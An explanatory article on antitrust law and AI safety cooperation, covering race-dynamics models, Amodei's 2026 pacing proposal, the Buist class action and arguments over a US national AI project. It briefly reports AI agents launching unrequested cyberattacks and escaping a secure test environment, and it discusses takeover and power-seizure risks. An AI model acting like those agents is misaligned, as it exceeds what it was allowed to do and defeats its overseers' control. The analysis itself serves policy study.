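# AI safety researchers on antitrust, concentrated power and the AI race with China

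## Background: competition, safety and what easing antitrust law can mean

Antitrust law, also called competition law, forbids rivals from agreeing to restrain competition and firms from monopolising a market or abusing a dominant position. It also blocks mergers that harm competition. People who work on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have argued about it since at least 2021, when Hua and Belfield published a legal analysis. The dispute concerns frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

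Competition among these companies can push them to neglect safety, because a company that spends months testing a model may lose ground to one that does not. But it also keeps any one of them from dominating a technology that much else may come to depend on.

There is some evidence both that competition puts pressure on safety work and that the AI industry is concentrated. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) cites Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under human control and resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". OpenAI's charter warns of a race in the late stages of AI development "without time for adequate safety precautions". These statements show that insiders feel the pressure, but not how much safety work it has displaced. Felstead also lists signs of concentration. One Taiwanese company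 has a near monopoly on advanced chips, one Dutch company has one on the machines that print them, and the think tank RAND sees features of a natural monopoly (a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several) in the AI models themselves. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* argues that AI's benefits will not spread if a handful of companies control the bottlenecks. An earlier Brookings commentary, *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), described the task for regulators as encouraging collaboration on safety without enabling anticompetitive alliances.

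### Three policies under one name

"Easing antitrust law" can mean any of the following:

- Letting rivals make safety agreements. The companies stay separate and go on competing, but the law lets them share findings about dangerous behaviour, test one another's models, or hold back a release together.
- Tolerating mergers, partnerships and dominant firms. The authorities let a deal through, or decline to break a company up. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* raises this possibility when it warns that breakups and forced data sharing may have unintended consequences for security.
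- Replacing rivals with a state-led project. One government leads or closely directs a single development effort, as in the national project for which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case in 2024.

Supporting one of these does not imply supporting another. A safety agreement leaves the number of companies unchanged, while a merger reduces it and doesn't require anyone to be careful. Felstead wants narrow protection for safety agreements and also thinks antitrust enforcers are right to worry about concentration in AI. Someone mainly concerned with the race with China could instead welcome a merger that strengthens the leading American company and oppose any joint delay. A national project might need no relief from antitrust law if a statute set it up and ordered companies to take part.

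The policies are easy to confuse in practice. In 2026, AI companies asked for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development jointly. The Trump administration treated the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every "contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would ban almost any business arrangement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, notes in its public guidance that even a partnership between two people restrains trade in some sense. The Supreme Court therefore decided long ago that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints.

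Courts have two main ways of deciding whether an agreement is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, are illegal whatever their reasons or effects. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, where the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

Which legal test applies matters a great deal to AI companies. Suppose three of them agree not to release any model above a certain capability until it has passed an agreed set of tests. In form, this is an agreement among competitors to limit output, which is, along with price fixing, the standard example of a per se violation. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause hold are also the evidence that an agreement exists.

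The rule of reason may not protect the companies either, because courts applying it consider only benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed safety test, since catastrophic AI risks fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. That is a reasonable hope, but a company's lawyers could hardly rely on it.

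According to the FTC's *The Antitrust Laws*, private parties harmed by a violation can sue for treble damages and ask a court to stop the practice. A customer who proves a loss of $10 million thus recovers $30 million. Most states also have their own antitrust laws, which state attorneys general or private plaintiffs enforce.

The Sherman Act outlaws monopolisation and attempts at it. A company may legally be large, but it may not use certain methods to gain or keep a monopoly. According to the FTC, Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly.

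In Europe the corresponding rule on agreements is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that have as their "object or effect" the restriction of competition. Among its examples are agreements that limit or control "production, markets, technical development, or investment", a description that fits a joint pause in AI development closely. The second paragraph makes such agreements void. The third provides an exemption, for which an agreement must meet four conditions:

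1. It helps companies make or distribute goods better, or it furthers technical or economic progress.
2. It allows consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. It imposes no restriction that is not indispensable to those aims.
4. It does not enable the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

Unlike the American per se rule, this text does not rule out any type of agreement in advance. Joint research on safety tests could plausibly meet all four conditions. A pause would be harder to justify, because its defenders would have to present slower development as a form of technical progress, perhaps on the ground that a safer model is a better product. The fourth condition would also be difficult to meet, because a pause works best when every leading company joins it, which is also when the least competition remains.

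### Existing routes to legal comfort in the United States

A company that is unsure how antitrust law applies to its plans can ask the Justice Department or the FTC. The Justice Department has no authority to give private parties advisory opinions. But for decades it has been willing to review proposed conduct and state in a business review letter whether it intends to take enforcement action, as its *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* explains. The FTC issues advisory opinions, which serve a similar purpose.

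To review a planned exchange of information, the Department of Justice asks for the names of the participants, a sample of everything they will exchange, the market shares of competitors outside the exchange, the ten largest customers, and the safeguards against leaks of company-specific data, according to its *What Is A Business Review?*. If the companies supply all this at the start, the Department has a non-binding target of answering within 60 to 90 days. In practice, answers took three to six months, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). The Department issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, then let the programme lapse, and restarted it on 8 July 2026.

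Six months is long enough that the models that prompted a request could be out of date when the letter arrives. Felstead cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. The letter also records only the Department's present intentions on the facts presented and, as Morrison Foerster note, does not bind courts or private litigants. A customer could still sue for treble damages over conduct that the Department had decided not to challenge.

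A statute helps more against private suits. The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, which extended a 1984 law, protects joint ventures in research and production. The term "joint venture" covers any group of activities by two or more parties for purposes such as experimenting, testing engineering techniques, building prototypes, or collecting and exchanging research information, so the parties need not form a new company. Congress thought companies might have misread antitrust law as hostile to useful cooperation, and its findings in the U.S. Code describe the Act as a clarification.

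The Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* describes two protections. The first is automatic and requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason rather than condemn it per se. To get the second, the parties must notify the Justice Department and the FTC, within 90 days of signing a written agreement, of who they are and what the venture is for. Once the government publishes a short notice, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, plus interest and legal costs. The customer with the $10 million loss would recover about $10 million instead of $30 million. The same limit applies to claims under state law. Notification does not bring official approval, and the government can still sue.

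The exclusions matter most for AI safety. The Act does not protect agreements that restrict what the participants produce outside the venture. It also does not protect agreements that restrict their other research, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to prevent the misappropriation of proprietary information. Two companies that set up a joint programme to test whether their models can help build biological weapons probably qualify for protection. But if they agree to stop training larger models until the tests are done, that clause falls outside the Act. The clause is then subject to ordinary antitrust law, including the per se rule and treble damages, though exclusion from the Act does not itself make it illegal.

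Notification is less suited to informal cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) observes that researchers who find a dangerous flaw need to call their counterparts at another company quickly, often without the kind of formal contract that a notification presupposes.

Companies could also consult general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which the FTC and the Justice Department issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into whether to write new ones. As of August, Just Security reported, they had issued none that dealt with AI security. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, surveyed antitrust experts about joint slowdowns. The most common answer was that agencies should offer guidance and that Congress should not enact an exemption.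 The Chamber quotes only a handful of unnamed respondents, so this shows at most a leaning within the profession.

### A model of the race

These legal rules matter for safety only if rivalry makes AI development more dangerous. The mechanism is usually called race dynamics, the pressure on each developer or country to cut safety work because a rival may get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure that makes the argument's assumptions explicit.

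Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Three quantities describe them:

- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill at building AI. Chance gives each team a value between 0 and some maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
- Safety level, *s*, is the amount of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If the team wins, *s* is also the probability that its AI works as intended. With probability 1 − *s* there is a disaster.
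- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down, and a less capable team can overtake a better one by taking more risk. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

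When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins. Its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 because a higher one would tempt the runner-up to cut corners. To overtake the leader at 0.4, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.2, which gives it about a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If it accepts defeat, it has a 40% chance of seeing the leader succeed, which is worth 0.5 to it. Both options come to about 0.2, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. If the leader had chosen 0.5, the runner-up could have won at just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would expect from losing. The size of the lead therefore limits how careful the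 leader can be without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it.

If the lead rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and enmity stays at 0.5, safety reaches 1 and the risk disappears. Keeping the lead at 0.2 and lowering enmity to 0.2 has the same effect. People who want to protect a front-runner's advantage are trying to increase the lead, while people who want rivals to trust one another are trying to reduce enmity. The formula gives no reason to prefer either approach.

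The model also has results on the number of teams and on what they know. The following chances of disaster come from putting an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

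In each row, more teams mean more danger. This holds generally for the top and bottom rows, but in the middle row it can reverse when skill matters much more than risk-taking. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

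Knowing more about capabilities tends to increase the danger, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. It is never more dangerous for teams to know nothing about capabilities, including their own, than to know something. Whether it is safer for each team to know only its own capability or for everyone's to be public varies, but public knowledge can be safer where enmity is low and taking risks helps a team win. The finding is a reason for caution about plans for companies to share more information, but it applies only to information about how close a rival is to winning. A warning about a flaw that several models share reveals little about that. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other, and so to agree to leave the equilibrium and be more careful together.

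The model simplifies heavily. It assumes that the race has one finish line and that only the winner's AI can do harm. Any team willing to go slowly can be completely safe, so nobody causes a disaster through ignorance or incompetence. All teams dislike each other equally, and no court or regulator constrains them. The model shows how a race could lead sensible people to take terrible risks, but it can't be used to estimate how large those risks are in the actual industry.

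The model's most important omission for antitrust policy is what happens after a team succeeds. It treats every success without a disaster as a good outcome for the winner, and the only other interests it includes are those of the losing teams. It has no term for the public or for what the winner does with its power. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that groups should merge, to reduce both the enmity and the number of teams. By that logic, the safest arrangement is a single project with no rivals, whether a monopolist or a government runs it. But if that project built a perfectly controllable AI and used it to seize a country, the danger that the research organisation Forethought analysed in 2025, the model would count the result as a complete success.

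## Safety agreements between rival companies and the case for a safe harbour

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, developers can leave a dangerous equilibrium if they trust one another enough to be careful together. Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021), in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, examines which safety agreements competition law would allow developers to make. Hua was a practising competition lawyer, and Belfield researched AI policy at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

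Researchers examined whether fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers would comply with Article 101, the EU rule on agreements between companies. A few of these forms concern a more distant future, such as a promise to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Companies could adopt most of the others now, including monitoring one another's safety work, reporting accidents, lending one another researchers, hiring outside auditors and agreeing on safety benchmarks. The rule also applies to foreign companies, including American ones, whose conduct affects trade in the EU. The European Commission, which enforces it, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

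EU law treats agreements that restrict competition "by object" more strictly than those that restrict it only "by effect". A restriction by object is so likely to do harm that the Commission need not examine its effects. Examples include price fixing, limits on output and payments to a rival to delay a product. Companies can still claim the exemption in Article 101(3) for such an agreement, but Hua and Belfield think it would be very hard to get. In practice, then, EU law is closer to the American per se rule than the treaty's wording suggests.

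### Three forms of cooperation under EU law

The "assist clause" in OpenAI's 2018 charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

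OpenAI's assist clause is a promise not to compete. Article 101 does not apply while OpenAI is the only company making it, because the article covers only coordination between companies. It could apply if other developers announced matching promises. In a 2016 case, the Commission took the preliminary view that container shipping lines had broken the law by publicly announcing future price rises, even without any direct contact between them. The Commission could see public assist clauses in the same way. The companies would be in breach as soon as they reached an understanding, even if no project ever came close to AGI.

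Actually helping the leader could be a second breach. Some joint research qualifies for a block exemption, a regulation that automatically clears a whole category of agreements. The version in force in 2021 covered companies working together to improve an existing technology only if their combined market share was no more than 25%, a limit that leading AI developers might well exceed. Without the exemption, they would have to prove that their cooperation met the four conditions of Article 101(3).

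Companies defending a safety agreement would argue that cooperation leads to a better-tested AI system. But they would have to show that racing makes AI more dangerous, and competition law generally assumes that rivalry gives consumers better products, including safer ones. Hua and Belfield also describe a "catch-22" in which an agreement that preserves more competition is more likely to be legal but does less to calm the race.

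Hua and Belfield advise each company to adopt and carry out an assist clause alone. OpenAI should not try to persuade rivals to copy its clause, and a company that wants to step back should slow or redirect its own research without discussing the timing with the leader. If the two companies must work together, they should start early, leave other viable competitors in the race, move the helper's researchers to safety work instead of dismissing them, and point to cost savings, which are easier to prove than gains in safety. Hua and Belfield admit that leaving competitors in the race runs against the main purpose of the clause. Acting alone has a similar drawback, since a company that slows down by itself has no assurance that anyone else will.

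In a "heads-up", a more modest form of cooperation, a company tells its rivals about a model before releasing it so that they can point out dangers it has missed. A heads-up could count as a restriction by object because it reveals future plans, which rivals can use to adjust their own, and because the conversation may turn into an agreement to delay the release. To win an exemption, the companies would need solid evidence of the gain in security and would have to show that no less restrictive method would achieve it. Hua and Belfield think there is such a method, which is for the company to send its material to an independent standards body for review against published criteria.

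Outside auditing carries the least antitrust risk of the three. An independent organisation inspects each company's systems and checks whether the company keeps its safety promises. This does not restrict competition as long as the auditor keeps one company's secrets from the others. An auditor that acted as a go-between for the companies could itself be liable. The Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand was held liable for helping a chemicals cartel, although it sold no chemicals. Hua and Belfield recommend that the auditor be independent of the companies that fund it, accept any developer on equal terms, and share sensitive findings only in aggregated or anonymous form. An audit run this way should hardly need the exemption.

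They conclude overall that fairly simple changes can greatly reduce the legal risk without defeating the purpose of the cooperation, except in hard cases such as an assist clause that takes effect late in the development of AGI. They take no position on whether competition law helps or hinders AI governance as a whole, but note that the two share some aims, including preventing concentrations of power.

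This analysis supports careful drafting more than new legislation. But it works much better for agreements on audits and benchmarks than for agreements meant to slow the race. It also deals mainly with European law, while the leading developers face treble damages in American courts.

### Does the law prevent cooperation?

The case for a safe harbour assumes that companies would cooperate more if the law were clearer. Felstead (2025) wrote cautiously in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny "may deter" joint testing, information sharing and the pooling of resources. He argued more firmly in Lawfare in 2026 that real and perceived legal uncertainty discourages such work.

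The evidence that legal caution delays safety warnings between rival companies is mostly anecdotal. Just Security's example of a researcher who needs to warn a rival about a dangerous flaw is plausible, but it doesn't show how often such warnings are delayed, or whether the researcher's employer would have allowed one if the law had been clear.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. In a 2019 review of its release of GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI reported that it had largely been unable to learn how other groups' attempts to replicate the model were going. In the passage that Hua and Belfield quote, OpenAI blamed the habit of keeping results private until publication and mentioned non-disclosure agreements, but not antitrust law. A safe harbour would do little to reduce that kind of secrecy.

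The commercial and legal obstacles to a joint slowdown are harder to separate. Felstead quotes one leading AI company saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The company's first worry is losing ground to rivals. The obvious remedy is a mutual promise, which antitrust law restricts. Legal relief would therefore matter most to companies that already want to act together and need assurance that the others will do the same.

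### What a safe harbour could cover

In 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, included an antitrust safe harbour in a list of tentative ideas for US AI policy. It would have covered collaboration on safety and security, and he noted that it would need careful limits to preserve the basic goals of antitrust policy. Felstead similarly looks for ways to allow safety cooperation while keeping the core principles of competition law.

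The European Commission set a precedent for temporary relief in April 2020, when it published a framework that let competitors cooperate, under certain conditions, to keep essential products in supply during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hua and Belfield thought this might lead to a more flexible reading of Article 101(3), which could also benefit AI companies.

The main American options differ in the conduct they protect and in whether they stop private lawsuits:

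| Form of relief | Sharing safety findings | Agreeing to slow down | Lawsuits by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines or a review letter | Yes, if the agency approves | Only if the agency is willing | Still possible, with treble damages |
| Notification under the 1993 research act | Yes, within a joint research venture | No, if it limits other research or output | Still possible, usually for actual damages only |
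| Narrow exemption passed by Congress | Yes | No | Blocked for the listed conduct |
| Broad exemption passed by Congress | Yes | Yes | Blocked |

The arguments for sharing warnings and for joint model testing support one of the first three rows, but not the fourth, which needs a separate argument that the companies should be free to decide jointly how fast AI advances. Some lawyers doubt that even a narrow exemption is necessary. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave companies more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. The antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce likewise tended to prefer guidance, though guidance would not stop customers from suing.

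### Agreements to slow down

Felstead calls a coordinated pause the sharpest form of the problem. Companies can defend joint testing by arguing that it gives customers a better product, a benefit antitrust law recognises. A slowdown withholds a better product, at least for a time, and mainly benefits the public.

AI companies defending a joint slowdown would have to argue that competition in the AI race endangers the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court refused to let a profession make much the same argument about its own competition. The Court held that such an argument was one for Congress, without finding that the engineers were wrong about safety, so a company could lose on this ground even if its fears were justified.

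European law makes a similar distinction. Hua and Belfield think voluntary guidance on what to publish or release will usually be lawful, especially if companies can choose among competing standards. Norms that forbid a release could be a restriction by object. They could also be abused, because the line between dangerous and harmless research is vague and an influential company could draw it to hold back a newcomer. Hua and Belfield suggest milder measures where these would be enough, such as publishing a redacted version or sharing the work only with a trusted group.

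Companies could agree on a common test with relatively little antitrust risk if the process is open and each decides for itself what to do about the result. The risk rises sharply once they promise one another to stop if a model fails.

### The dispute over a waiver

The idea of antitrust relief had already reached Congress before it became a public controversy in September 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill.

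That month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research.

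By "pacing", Amodei means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
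3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The first step resembles the outside audits that Hua and Belfield consider low-risk, and a company can take it alone. The second step raises antitrust problems, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. A waiver for conversations might not cover a binding limit on progress, so the companies would probably need something broader to carry out the whole second step.

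Two days after the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, its head of policy, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This is some evidence that fear of legal consequences does not prevent all cooperation, though the companies might have gone further with legal protection.

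On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI under section 1 of the Sherman Act. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the slowdown reduced the value of subscriptions. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

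The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. They allege that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" the agreement, and they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. As Stan points out, the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They have little need to after *Professional Engineers*, since a sincere concern for safety would not excuse the agreement.

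They also argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. If courts accept this, a company takes a risk merely by asking in public whether a safety agreement would be legal. That is an argument for a standing safe harbour that companies could rely on without having to ask.

The claim has weak points. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Lehane confirmed joint work, but that does not establish that anyone promised to slow down. The plaintiffs must also show that they received less than they would have without the alleged agreement. A pause that one company decides on alone does not violate section 1, and companies sometimes pause for their own reasons. Fortune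 reported later in September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, because a company might want permission to coordinate until regulation arrives. Law360 also reported that the Trump administration accused the companies of "moat-digging", but that charge concerned their bid for a broad exemption, which was a larger request than the one in Amodei's essay.

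The strength of the charge depends on the terms of the slowdown. If only the leading companies slow down, their smaller rivals gain time to catch up, so the slowdown is a poor way for the leaders to protect themselves from competition. The charge is stronger if the leaders also write safety standards that newcomers cannot afford to meet, or if they use the agreement to save money on research while keeping their customers. An exemption could guard against some of this by requiring open membership, outside supervision and an expiry date.

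### Pacing by government order

A government could also set the pace itself, and the companies would then need much less relief from antitrust law. If Congress required every developer to pass certain tests before training a larger model, each company would be obeying the law, and customers would have no agreement between rivals to challenge. In *Buist*, the plaintiffs stress that no agency compelled the alleged slowdown. Fortune reports that they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Antitrust law generally protects such requests, even joint ones. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), where railways had campaigned together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry.

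The government mediation that Amodei favours would need a statute behind it, because informal encouragement from officials would not be enough to protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices and gone along with it. The Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a specific procedure for approval and the companies had not used it. AI companies that agreed on a pace of development at a meeting hosted by the White House would run a similar risk.

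Even with a government order, a narrow safe harbour could still be useful. Regulators would need technical advice on where to set the limits, and companies might have to compare sensitive test results to provide it. But the companies would not need permission to fix the pace among themselves, the most contentious part of their request. The difficulty with an order is mainly political, because officials who regard a slowdown as a way of keeping competitors out have little reason to impose one.

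## The race with China: a national project, a protected lead or a slowdown

Officials who accept that slower AI development would be safer may still refuse to order it because they fear that China would overtake the United States. In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) started from the same fear and concluded that the US government should take charge of developing advanced AI.

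### Aschenbrenner's argument

His book-length essay builds the case in five steps:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, is near. The computing power used in training was growing about threefold a year, and algorithms were becoming more efficient at a similar rate. Extending those trends made it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. Millions of copies could then compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year.
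2. Superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 soldiers and killed at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could matter as much, because the leader would race through a century of military technology in under a decade. It might even find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces.
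3. China can compete. It can make adequate chips, and in ten years it has built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It can also steal American algorithms, or the weights of a finished model (the numbers that training produces).
4. Private companies can't protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and nobody should trust them to command it. A chief executive in control of it might be able to overthrow the government.
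5. So the government will take over, and it should. Aschenbrenner expects a project by 2027 or 2028. He calls this mainly a prediction, but he also argues that no other arrangement is sane.

In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner writes that the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). They might become defence contractors like Boeing, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud computing firms, but he does not expect outright nationalisation. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could go back to developing civilian products.

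Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly for the sake of safety. *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that with a two-month lead, the United States would rush through the most dangerous stage of development, while a two-year lead would let it delay by six months or move much of its computing power to safety research. This matches the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a larger lead lets the front-runner be more careful. But Aschenbrenner also notes that Western companies would have to coordinate before they could give up any of their lead for safety. Merging them into one project removes this problem, because that project can slow down without a rival's consent.

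Neither of these chapters mentions antitrust law. The plan amounts to replacing rival companies with a state-led project, which is one of the policies that people call easing antitrust. But if the companies merged voluntarily, antitrust authorities would have to let most of the industry combine. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to be involved, and it could settle the legal question by statute.

### How the forecasts have fared

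Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done much better than his political ones. By May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard on a personal website, most of his predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track. But the companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions and the democracies had not formed a coalition. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so these results are provisional. Amodei called for pacing in September because of self-accelerating progress, the feedback loop Aschenbrenner described, though it has not yet produced a decade of progress in a year.

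The US government has become more involved in AI without taking control of it. Executive Order 14409 kept a voluntary approach to frontier AI but set up a classified government assessment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The government also briefly restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, as The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reports. In June, Trump said he was open to partial public ownership of AI companies, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026).

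In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests the president might be able to create one under the Defense Production Act, which gives the executive some power over private industry. According to the scorecard, nobody had used the Act for that purpose.

Aschenbrenner was right that Chinese developers would exploit American work, but they have not needed to steal model weights to do it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, describes large-scale "distillation", in which developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. Moving the researchers and the weights to a guarded site would not stop this as long as the public could still use the models. Comparisons with the Manhattan Project need care partly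 because it had no customers. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more generally that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

### Would a national project provoke an attack?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's premises for the sake of argument and try to show that they count against racing. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. If Chinese spies could get into the project, China would keep pace and the US would lose its lead. If they could not, China would have reason to attack the data centres before the project finished.

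Katzke and Futerman consider three ways an American project could escape this dilemma and reject them all. China might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but the project's power plants, supply chains and staff would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

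They also argue that a decisive advantage requires very fast progress, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. People are also most likely to lose control of the technology when progress is fast.

In their view, the two countries face a trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, about 11%, so even weak verification could sustain a deal. This result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government that expected to win safely, and valued that at 11, would do better to race whatever its rival did.

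Aschenbrenner could reply that a long lead makes a safe victory likely, and that a treaty would be fragile because a country that broke it in secret might need only months to gain the upper hand. He takes the threat of attack seriously and expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous". His answer is that once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits in return for Chinese restraint. But the offer would come when China had most reason to strike, and China would have to trust a country that would soon be able to break its promise with impunity.

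In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a theory they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state that sees a rival making a bid for dominance would begin with espionage and then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs. If that failed, the state could attack power and cooling systems through computer networks, and finally bomb the data centres. In their view, no state would make the bid because it would expect this response.

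Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a national project would be an obvious target, because satellites could see it and many of its best researchers would be Chinese nationals. Burying the data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also reject a voluntary moratorium that would begin when dangerous capabilities appear, because armed forces want those capabilities. They would rather maintain the standoff with agreed warnings, remote data centres and inspections.

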